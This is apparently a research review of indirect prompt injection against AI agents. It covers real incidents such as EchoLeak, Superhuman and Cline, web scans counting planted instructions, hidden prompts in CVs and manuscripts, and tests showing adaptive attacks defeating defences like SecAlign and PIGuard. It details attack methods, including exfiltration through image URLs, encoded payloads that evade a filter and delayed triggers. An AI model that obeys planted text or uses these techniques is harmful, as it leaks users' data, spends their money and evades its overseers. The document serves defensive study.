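Evidence about real products and attackers comes from demonstrations, incident reports and web scans. In a demonstration, a researcher attacks a deployed product, usually through an account the researcher controls. An incident report describes a malicious attack and may establish what damage it did. A web scan counts the instructions people have planted in pages, whether or not any model has followed them.

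### From a leaked prompt to leaked emails

In February 2023, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got Microsoft's new Bing Chat to print its system prompt, which included the internal codename Sydney. He used a direct injection that told the model to ignore its instructions and repeat the text before his message. Microsoft confirmed that the rules in it were genuine. Liu's original wording soon stopped working, but he recovered the text with a different request. The leak embarrassed Microsoft but exposed no customer data.

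In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a far more serious vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, documents and chats. The attacker sent an employee an ordinary-looking email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and followed the instructions in it.

The instructions made Copilot put private text into the web address of an image in its reply. When the employee's browser tried to load the image, it sent that address to a server, without the employee having to click anything. Microsoft allowed images only from approved domains, but Aim found an approved Microsoft service that would pass the request on. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported that no customers had been affected.

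A similar attack worked on Superhuman, an email product with an AI assistant. PromptArmor, a security company, sent an email containing a planted instruction to a test inbox and asked the assistant to summarise recent mail. The assistant submitted the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical ones, to the attacker's Google Form. Willison (2026), in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, traces the leak to a rule that let the product load images from Google's document domain. Google Forms is on the same domain and records data included in a request's URL, so loading an "image" from a form's URL submitted the data. Superhuman treated the report as an urgent incident and issued a fix.

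An agent that can browse can leak data without the user's browser loading an image. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT Deep Research zero-click vulnerability fixed by OpenAI* (2025) describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material and writes a long report. When the user had connected the agent to Gmail, a crafted email made it leak information from the inbox with no visible sign. The user only had to start the research.

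### From reading to acting

Ben Nassi and colleagues attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations in 2025. They put instructions in an invitation, and Gemini read them when the user asked about upcoming events. Gemini could control devices in the user's home, so the instructions could switch on a boiler or open the shutters. In some versions, the instructions delayed the action until the user typed an ordinary word such as "thanks", so that the user seemed to have triggered it. The researchers told Google before publishing, and Google added defences, including asking the user to confirm sensitive actions. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* cites the attack as evidence that a planted prompt can have effects outside a computer. Google (2025) had listed calendar invitations, emails and documents as carriers of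 indirect injection in June of that year.

Manus, an agent that runs code on its own server, has been broken in at least two ways. In 2025, Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* showed that planted text could make Manus open its internal code editor to the internet and send the attacker the address and password. Manus could use the tool that opened the connection without a person's approval.

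TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the security company Salt Labs later attacked Manus by email. Manus flagged the first hidden instruction the researchers sent, but they noticed that it had begun to follow the instruction before a safety mechanism interrupted it. They therefore looked for a form the mechanism would not recognise, and eventually disguised a small program in an unusual encoding. Manus ran the program on its server while trying to decode the text, and warned the user only afterwards.

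Salt Labs showed that an email could run code inside Manus but did not demonstrate a theft, because the program in this test was harmless. It reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, and the attack no longer works. Many people would be exposed to a flaw like this, since 36% of consumers in a 2026 Menlo survey quoted by TechRadar had given agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts.

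### What a demonstration proves

A successful attack proves that a product had a flaw on the day of the test. It doesn't show how often the attack would work, because researchers seldom report how many attempts failed. It also doesn't show how common such flaws are, because teams that find nothing have little to publish. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that broke agents, including Claude for Chrome, in four ways within ten days in July 2026. The count is high, but it depends on how many researchers were looking.

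eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports figures that Meta disclosed in November 2026 about its Muse agent. Researchers had sent more than 630 reports, and Meta accepted 64 and paid about $1.2 million for them. One $90,000 award was for an attack in which a web page imitated messages from Muse's own browsing tool and caused the agent to take actions its safeguards should have blocked. This is an example, in a commercial product, of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The largest award, $300,000, was for an authentication flaw that did not involve injection.

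These 64 findings cover every kind of flaw, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for injection. A rejected report might also describe a real problem that fell outside the programme's rules.

Fixes are hard to assess from outside. Meta reports that its classifiers now detect the original technique and 100 variations of it, but according to eWEEK, nobody has independently checked this and Meta gave no false alarm rate. On 24 November, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious page expose a user's chats. Blocking one route, such as images from one domain, does not make the model less likely to follow planted text. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes injection as a problem that Google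 must keep working on rather than one it can solve permanently.

### Confirmed attacks through coding tools

Coding agents are attractive targets because they run commands and often have access to the credentials that developers use to publish software. In July 2025, an outsider got a malicious prompt into Amazon's Q Developer extension for the code editor VS Code, instructing the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the prompt in an official release. According to Amazon, an error in the code stopped the prompt from running and no customer lost anything.

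An attack on Cline, another coding agent, went further and reached its users. Cline's developers used an AI model to sort the problem reports that anyone could file on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a way to plant instructions for that model in a report's title and use them to work towards the credentials for publishing Cline. Eight days later, somebody released a tampered version, which users downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Khan said another person had found his test attack and used it.

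The tampered version installed OpenClaw, a genuine AI agent that the users had not asked for. The same access would have let the attacker distribute something much more harmful. The case also shows how a few words in a public form can affect thousands of people who never used the model that processed those words. The attacker had to manipulate only one model, because the tampered version then reached users through ordinary software distribution.

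Amazon's attacker first got into the software supply chain and used it to deliver a prompt, whereas Cline's attacker used a prompt to get into the supply chain. A defence that only screens what users' agents read would not have helped Cline's users, because the attacker manipulated the developer's model.

### Pages that ask agents for money

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns against AI agents that the security company found on the open web in 2026. In one, an attacker published fake documentation for a Python library and pushed it up the search results. In text hidden from human visitors, the attacker told agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and supplied a card payment link. The page also had code to send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a particular wallet. Zscaler traced the page to an account with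 ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site.

The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the attacker may have used the wallet in earlier schemes. The page also showed the payment options to human developers, so even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent sent it.

Zscaler then tested the page on an agent it had built, with pretend money and no spending limit. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These payments happened in Zscaler's own sandbox, though it calls the result "measurable real-world impact". The test shows that the page could trick an agent that is free to spend money, but a real agent might have a spending limit or ask its user first.

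The second campaign imitated DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to rank the fake site first. Here, the information available to the model mattered a great deal:

- With the real DeBank site included for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake.
- With other web sources but not the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With the fake site alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

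One retelling made these campaigns sound more alarming. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, correctly reported that the results came from sandboxed tests. But the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, claims that the campaigns resulted in financial losses, which Zscaler did not report. An estimate of harm based on counting database entries would therefore count this one wrongly.

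Underhill (2026) reported in August, in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, that criminals were developing tools for attacking agents with indirect prompt injection. Such tools would reduce the effort and skill an attack requires, although their existence doesn't show that anyone has lost money to them.

There are probably more victims than have been confirmed, but how many more is unknown. A person whose agent pays $3 for a fake key may never notice, or may blame a stolen card. Planted text can also make the agent leave the action out of its reply, as many attacks in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena did. A company investigating a data leak needs a record of what its agent read, and has little incentive to publish what it finds. Security vendors, which publish many of the reports, have the opposite incentive because news of attacks helps them sell protection.

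### Counting planted instructions

The largest published count of instructions planted on the web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, by Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), working with Giancarlo Pellegrino. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions.

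Many of the matches came from tutorials and news articles about injection, so the researchers reviewed them to find text addressed to a model. They inspected some matches individually and labelled others in groups with the same structure. They accepted 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. The accepted matches were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000.

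The researchers found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers. They searched for the same phrases there, so these cases can't be used to estimate how common injections are, but they help to show what people plant. The table covers all 15,387 injections. One injection can have several aims, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

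| Aim of the instruction | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the model or its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract a system prompt or secret | 13 | 10 |

The share of injections that counts as malicious depends heavily on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption, promotion and extraction as offensive. By that definition, up to 68% of the injections could be malicious. But nearly all the disruption consists of requests for useless output, such as a list of random numbers. Attempts to extract secrets, together with the 157 injections that contain destructive or similar commands, make up about 1%.

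Much of the disruption is probably self-defence by website owners. At least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection must have both disruptive and protective instructions (1,864 + 1,795 − 2,042). A site owner who wants to keep a profile out of an AI company's training data might well try to spoil the output of any program that collects it. About 78% of all injections were in the site operator's own material, and only 1.4% were in comments or other visitor contributions.

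The number of hosts also overstates how many people were involved. One template, which makes the model repeat a fixed phrase indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost exactly once on each. The most likely explanation is a single operator or a shared piece of software. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections.

The researchers also looked for older copies of the Common Crawl pages. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already had an injection then. Many planted instructions therefore last a long time. This method can't measure how many disappear, because it starts from pages that still had an injection in October 2025.

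### How Google and Unit 42 counted

In an analysis published in April 2026, Google also searched Common Crawl for common prompt injection phrases, had Gemini judge the purpose of each match, and then had people review the results. It found pranks, requests to add context to a summary, attempts to promote a business, and traps for unwanted crawlers, including one that sent AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several commands to delete files, and thought most of them were experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

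Google reports that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It doesn't give counts or the malicious share of all the injections it found, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The rise is some evidence of growing interest, but two data points three months apart don't establish a trend. Google found few examples of the more advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025.

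*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has a more alarmed tone and describes injection as "actively weaponized". It uses the company's own monitoring data and classifies injections by intent. The largest groups were attempts to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) and get past an AI content moderator (9.5%). Unit 42 doesn't publish totals or explain how its data relates to the web as a whole, so these percentages can't be compared directly with the Common Crawl counts.

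Unit 42's strongest example is a page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. The page contained 24 separate attempts to make an AI advert checker approve it, hidden in different ways, with each method labelled in the code. That is much more work than most pranks involve, and the seller had an obvious motive. But Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working advert checker.

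Some of Unit 42's cases are easier to dismiss. One page contains an instruction to send $5,000 through a payment link, and another contains an instruction for the model to print "cabbage" five million times. Unit 42 rates severity by the attacker's goal, so a hidden instruction for an agent to delete its database counts as critical, however unlikely the agent is to obey.

Google and Unit 42 differ partly in emphasis. A few people are clearly trying to commit fraud, while many more are playing, protecting their pages or seeking attention. The vendors' reports also overlap. Unit 42 and Zscaler both list a site that tries to make agents buy running shoes, so adding their lists together would count it twice.

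All of these searches miss some injections. Phrase searches miss unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would miss many injections in other languages. Common Crawl contains little social media and nothing behind a login. An attacker can also show the injection only to visitors that look like AI agents. Scans are therefore less likely to find injections planted by careful criminals than those planted by pranksters.

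### Whether the planted instructions work

A planted instruction can do harm only if an agent opens the page, its software passes the text to the model, and the model follows the instruction. For a theft or payment, the agent also needs suitable tools and permissions. Most of the injections Khodayari and colleagues found are in places people don't see. More than half are in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends before a page, and many programs that read web pages discard these headers.

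The researchers tested 100 injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page containing each injection. They supplied every page in four forms, making 5,200 runs, and inspected each response by hand. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs, or 1.6%.

| Form of the page | Instruction followed | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
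| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text was riskiest, probably because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading because many of those runs failed when the page was too long for the model. The plain text results can also mislead, since stripping the code removes headers and comments, and some instructions may never have reached the model.

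Small open models followed 8% of the injections in plain text, compared with 2.4–3.4% for the other groups. In six runs, a model flagged the malicious instruction but still followed it, for instance by switching to German.

These rates come from a single task without tools and from a collection made up mostly of crude, copied templates. An agent with a payment tool might be easier or harder to fool, so the 1.6% figure can't be used to estimate how often theft would succeed. But because the rate is so low, multiplying the number of planted instructions by the success rate of a good attack would greatly exaggerate the danger from the pages now on the web.

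### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants plant instructions for the models that employers use to sort applications. Khodayari and colleagues found 40 pages containing 48 injections that promoted a job candidate. Unit 42 describes a personal website with an invisible instruction for an AI system to rate the site's owner as extremely qualified.

The real number is almost certainly far higher than 48, since most applicants upload their CVs to private systems that crawlers can't reach. Web scans therefore can't show how common the practice is or whether it gets anyone an interview. To test the latter, employers would have to compare the model's decisions with and without the hidden text. *LongPIBench* showed that planted text could greatly distort a model's rating of a CV, but an employer's software might remove invisible text first, and a recruiter might notice an odd recommendation.

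Some employers also use this method to spot automated applications. They put instructions in application forms that only an AI agent is likely to follow, such as a request to include a particular word. This works the same way as an attack on the applicant's agent, but the aim is to enforce a rule about who fills in the form.

### Hidden text in academic manuscripts

Academic manuscripts offer better evidence, because many authors post them publicly before or during review. According to *Publish to Perish* (2025), people discovered in June 2025 that several papers on the preprint site arXiv contained instructions for AI reviewers. One paper had them in white text at the end. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an audit the following month that found 18 such preprints.

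*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reproduces the hidden prompts from the papers. At least ten papers contained a short demand for a positive review, and some of these also told the reviewer to mention no weaknesses. Others told the model to recommend acceptance or listed strengths it should praise. The paper describes its count as a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. Authors can remove the prompts from later versions, and the search would miss manuscripts sent privately to journals.

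Controlled tests show that hidden prompts can work when a reviewer gives the whole file to a model. *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper on AI-written peer reviews, describes an experiment with four commercial models and 26 rejected conference papers, which presumably had real weaknesses for a reviewer to find. Carefully written hidden prompts reliably changed the tone of the reviews. But models wrote the reviews in these tests, and nobody knows how many of the 18 preprints were reviewed by one. Even if a model wrote a glowing review, an editor might have overruled it.

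Searching for hidden text would not remove the incentive to tailor papers to AI reviewers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. A filter for planted instructions would not catch these papers, because they contain no instructions or hidden text.

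## Tests of trained defences and filters

An agent that reads emails or web pages will eventually read an injection. Its developer can try to make the model ignore commands in outside text, or use a filter to remove them before they reach the model. Several defences of both kinds stopped almost every attack in their designers' tests, but most failed when other researchers revised the attacks to get around them.

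### Marking outside text

The easiest defences to deploy change only the prompt. Keegan Hines and colleagues proposed one called spotlighting in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). In its simplest version, the developer puts a symbol at each end of a document and tells the model never to obey anything between the symbols. A stronger version, datamarking, inserts a special symbol throughout the document, so that every part of an injection is marked.

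*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a variant for emails that inserts a marker every eight characters. It worked mainly by splitting the injection's key phrases into unusual tokens, which made the model less likely to act on them but still able to summarise the email. This suggests that the markers disrupt the attacker's commands more than they teach the model where the commands came from.

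In prompt sandwiching, the software repeats the user's request after the outside text, so the attacker's command is no longer the last instruction the model reads.

### Training a model to ignore planted commands

Other defences change the model's weights. A 2024 OpenAI paper by Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced one of these, the instruction hierarchy, which trains the model to rank tool output below the user's request.

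StruQ, which Sizhe Chen, Julien Piet and others published the same year, starts by reserving special delimiters for the boundary between instructions and data. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, a filter deletes any copies of these delimiters from untrusted text, which stops an attacker from forging the boundary. The designers then train the model on inputs that contain injections, using the answer to the real task as the target. If *x* is the input and *y*<sub>good</sub> is that answer, training minimises

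−log P(*y*<sub>good</sub> | *x*)

In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued that this objective makes a good answer more likely but need not make a particular bad answer much less likely, because a language model can produce an enormous number of different answers. They therefore gave the model both a good answer and a bad one, and trained it to prefer the good one.

In one of their examples, the developer asks for a Python function that does the task described in the data. The data describes checking whether a number is prime, then adds a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Software can produce such examples by joining two entries from an ordinary training set, so nobody has to write injections or label answers by hand.

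For each example, SecAlign minimises

−log σ(β[log(P(*y*<sub>good</sub>)/P<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>good</sub>)) − log(P(*y*<sub>bad</sub>)/P<sub>0</sub>(*y*<sub>bad</sub>))])

Here P is an answer's probability under the model being trained, and P<sub>0</sub> is its probability before this training began. Both depend on the input. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the researchers set β to 0.1. At the start, P and P<sub>0</sub> are equal, so the expression in square brackets is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training divides the bad answer's probability by *e*<sup>20</sup> and leaves the good answer's unchanged, the expression becomes 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13.

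Chen and colleagues tested SecAlign with handwritten injections and with three automated methods that search for effective wording. None of the handwritten injections succeeded. The table shows success rates for the strongest automated attack on each model.

| Model | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

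They took this as a sign that SecAlign would generalise to "unknown and yet-to-come attacks". But the test was narrow. All 208 inputs contained the same injected command, to print a particular word, and an attack succeeded only if the reply began with that word. The models had no tools. For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4o mini, which reportedly uses the instruction hierarchy, and measured an attack success rate of 1%. They could run only handwritten attacks on it, because the automated ones needed access to the weights.

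### Giving data its own embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A word normally gets the same embedding in a developer's instruction as in a stranger's email, so the model has to distinguish instructions from data using the surrounding text. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. In two dimensions, this rotation turns (3, 1) into (−1, 3). The embedding then marks each token as instruction or data from the first layer onward.

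In tests on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, ASIDE reduced the success of both direct and indirect injection without safety training. The tests covered only single exchanges, in which instructions and data are clearly distinct. In a longer session, a user may ask an agent to carry out the steps in a file, and the software would have to determine whether to treat the file's tokens as instructions or data. The model also may not use the information that the rotation supplies, so the rotation offers no guarantee like the one parameterised queries give a database.

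### Detectors

A detector examines outside text separately from the model that performs the task. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small classifier, fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. It scores each text, and the software around the agent typically discards any text that scores above a threshold. PIGuard and Protect AI's detector work in much the same way. Training on known attacks makes a classifier more likely to rely on their typical wording, which would explain why Prompt Guard did little better than chance on Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's plausible business emails.

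Two other detectors test how a model responds to the suspect text. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably distracted it and may contain an injection. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a request to summarise what the tools returned. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the outside text, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

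### Attacks revised against each defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) criticised most designers for testing their defences against a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search not adjusted to the defence. They attacked 12 defences, including spotlighting, StruQ, Prompt Guard and Meta SecAlign, a 70B model trained with an improved version of SecAlign. They presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

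They looked for attacks in four ways, each of which repeatedly proposes a text, scores it and revises the best attempts:

- Gradient methods use the model's weights to estimate which changes of token would make the attacker's preferred output more likely.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for texts that work.
- Evolutionary search has a language model rewrite the most successful attempts so far, guided by the target's responses.
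- Human contestants, more than 500 of them, wrote their own attacks for a share of $20,000 in prizes.

The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for the majority were near zero. The next table gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a standard template from AgentDojo, and the search could make up to 800 attempts in each of 80 scenarios. The last column counts only scenarios where the search succeeded.

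| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Fixed attack | Search | Median attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor (Google) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

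PIGuard held up best, but the attack success rate against it still rose from 0% to 71%. The rate against Meta SecAlign, which is not in the table because it is itself a model, rose from 5% to 96%. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried, usually by using text that imitated a system prompt. Zhou and colleagues' defensive suffix, which targets jailbreaks rather than injection, failed against 98% of attacks.

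Attacks on MELON succeeded more often when the attacking model knew how the defence worked. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% success rate without that knowledge. After the researchers described the mechanism to the attacking model, it soon began writing conditional injections that told the agent to behave differently if it was only summarising. The forbidden tool call then appeared in only one of the two runs that MELON compares, and the success rate rose to 95%.

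The outcome also depended on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a defence, 47% with spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The fall from 75% to 47% with spotlighting is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness. They expect more attempts to close the gap, but many searches stopped improving after 100 or 200 attempts, so an attacker might need to restart the search several times, not just run it for longer.

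The contestants as a group succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried all 29 managed 75%. In the contest, spotlighting sometimes seemed to help attackers. The share of successful submissions rose from 29% to 44% against Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 11% to 3% against Grok 4. These rates are a poor measure of how much a defence helps, because each comparison used a single pair of user and attacker tasks, and contestants of varying skill chose how often to submit.

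### Attackers with less information

Earlier in 2025, Qiusi Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences for agents in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*. They bypassed every one, with attack success rates above 50%.

Real attackers may know much less than these researchers did. Nasr's search, for example, received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave its attacker only a count of how often each injection worked. The attacker was given no information about which defence was in place or what the user had asked, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had only six rounds to rewrite each injection.

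This got past some filters. On agents running GPT-4o mini, the success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% with the fixed attack to 28.0%. Against DataFilter, which uses a language model to clean the text, it rose from 12.6% to 33.4%, and against Protect AI from 7.2% to 15.4%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard was only 4.6%. These rates are much lower than those Nasr's team achieved, but the attack required far less effort and information.

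Ma and colleagues also found that a low attack success rate may have little to do with the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so even a filter that does nothing will appear to stop the attack on that model.

Filters did worst when the user's request was vague. If a user asks an agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the page determines what the agent does. An attacker can then add what looks like another item on the list, with no command for a filter to recognise. On GPT-4o mini, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard was 54.2% for such requests, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified the action and all its details.

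### Fifteen rounds instead of one

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker gains from seeing its attempts fail. They had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attack one another in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds, across 21 scenarios. The attacking model remembered earlier rounds, while the defending model started afresh each round.

| Defending model | Broken in round 1 | Broken within 15 rounds |
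|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Extra attempts alone can't explain the increase. In a separate test on three scenarios, two attackers each had 15 tries per contest. The one that could see its previous attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and the other won none. But the researchers had revised their scenarios partly to make successful attacks emerge over several rounds, which makes the first-round rates unusually low. The models also had no real tools, and many of the scenarios tested only whether a model would write something prohibited.

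The same study tested a defence in which one added paragraph reminded the defending model to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this cut the attacker's wins from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. In a scenario where attackers forged reviewers' scores to get a paper accepted, wins fell from 13 of 45 to none. In one where they tried to extract a password, wins stayed at 18 of 45. This is largely unsurprising, because a rule about contradictory text does not apply when a model mentions a password while explaining something else.

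A defender that remembered earlier rounds also did better, losing 17 of 54 contests instead of 31. It would lose this advantage if the attacker could open a new session for every attempt, as someone sending unrelated emails often can.

### Thousands of copies of one trick

To prepare a model for adaptive attackers, developers can run an automated attacker against it, collect the injections that work, and train the model to resist them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection of injections gives better protection.

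The researchers ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against the small model Qwen3 4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on each tool's injections and attacked them with three methods that the copies had not seen. They did the same with Llama 3.1 8B, using two training methods for each model: supervised training, in which the model copies correct actions, and reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and receives a reward. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke.

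| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3 4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |

The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four setups, but two of those differences were only one or two tasks. The third, between 11 and 19 tasks, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two collections were equally good and the runs independent. The experiment was also a stress test, as Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* points out. The researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on an undefended Qwen3 4B. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily improve protection, but only weak evidence that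 it reduces protection.

The proposed explanation is that attack tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by rewording that trick. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's designers reported that their tool met the variety requirement by changing capitalisation or adding irrelevant text.

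He and colleagues had a language model describe the technique behind each attack, then grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques. Their own attack tool receives an extra reward of

*s*(1 − *e*)

where *s* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *e* is a score from 0 to 1 for how completely the techniques already found explain it. A successful attack with *e* = 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, while one with *e* = 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, however original it is. A language model assigns *e*, and Help Net Security notes that the researchers have not checked its scores against human judgement.

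Models trained on the resulting attacks did better in all four setups, where attacks broke between 1 and 8 of the 40 tasks. This collection was also the largest of the three, at 8,299 injections for Qwen3 4B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. It is, however, evidence against size itself being a problem.

The complete PIPETTE method also trains the model to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the software compares each token's probability under two hints, one to ignore the injection and one to obey it. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first hint and 0.2 under the second gets a score of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. Scoring each token identifies which part of a long run went wrong, unlike a single score for the whole run.

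Against an evolutionary search of up to 248 attempts per task, PIPETTE compared well with other trained defences:

| Model | Without PIPETTE | Other trained defence | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b on the instruction hierarchy, but this didn't prevent the 92.5% attack success rate. PIPETTE's figures need a harder test, because the model writing these attacks had only 4 billion parameters and the researchers didn't tell it how PIPETTE works. Nasr's search used the far more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding a description of the defence raised the attack's success rate against MELON from 76% to 95%.

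### False alarms and lost work

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more injections but also discards more harmless text. Because injections are rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one document in a thousand contains an injection, and a detector catches 90% of injections while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless documents. Among 100,000 documents, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 999, so about 8% of its alarms are real. On the open web, where Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one page in 124,000, the same detector would flag roughly 1,240 harmless pages for each page with an injection.

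False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they read many texts for one task. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts, an agent that reads 30 of them has a 26% chance of losing at least one, assuming the errors are independent. That text may be the invoice or message the user asked about.

In Nasr's tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and Protect AI each cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 74% to 39%. Ma and colleagues likewise found that these two filters reduced task completion by between a quarter and a half on every model they tested. In tests by He and colleagues on Qwen3 4B, however, the agent completed 64% of tasks with PIGuard and 62% without it. All three teams drew on AgentDojo, so the disagreement may come from differences in threshold or in how the software handles flagged text. A developer therefore can't rely on published figures and has to measure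 a filter's effect on task completion in the product itself.

Prompt Guard has little effect on an agent's ability to complete tasks when there is no attack, but it does more harm during one. In one test by He and colleagues on Qwen3 4B, it reduced the attack success rate from 46% to 0.24%. However, the agent completed the user's task in only 16% of attacked runs, compared with 32% for an undefended agent, because the filter discarded the whole tool result along with the injection. An attacker who only wants to keep an agent from reading a particular email could exploit this by adding an obvious injection to it.

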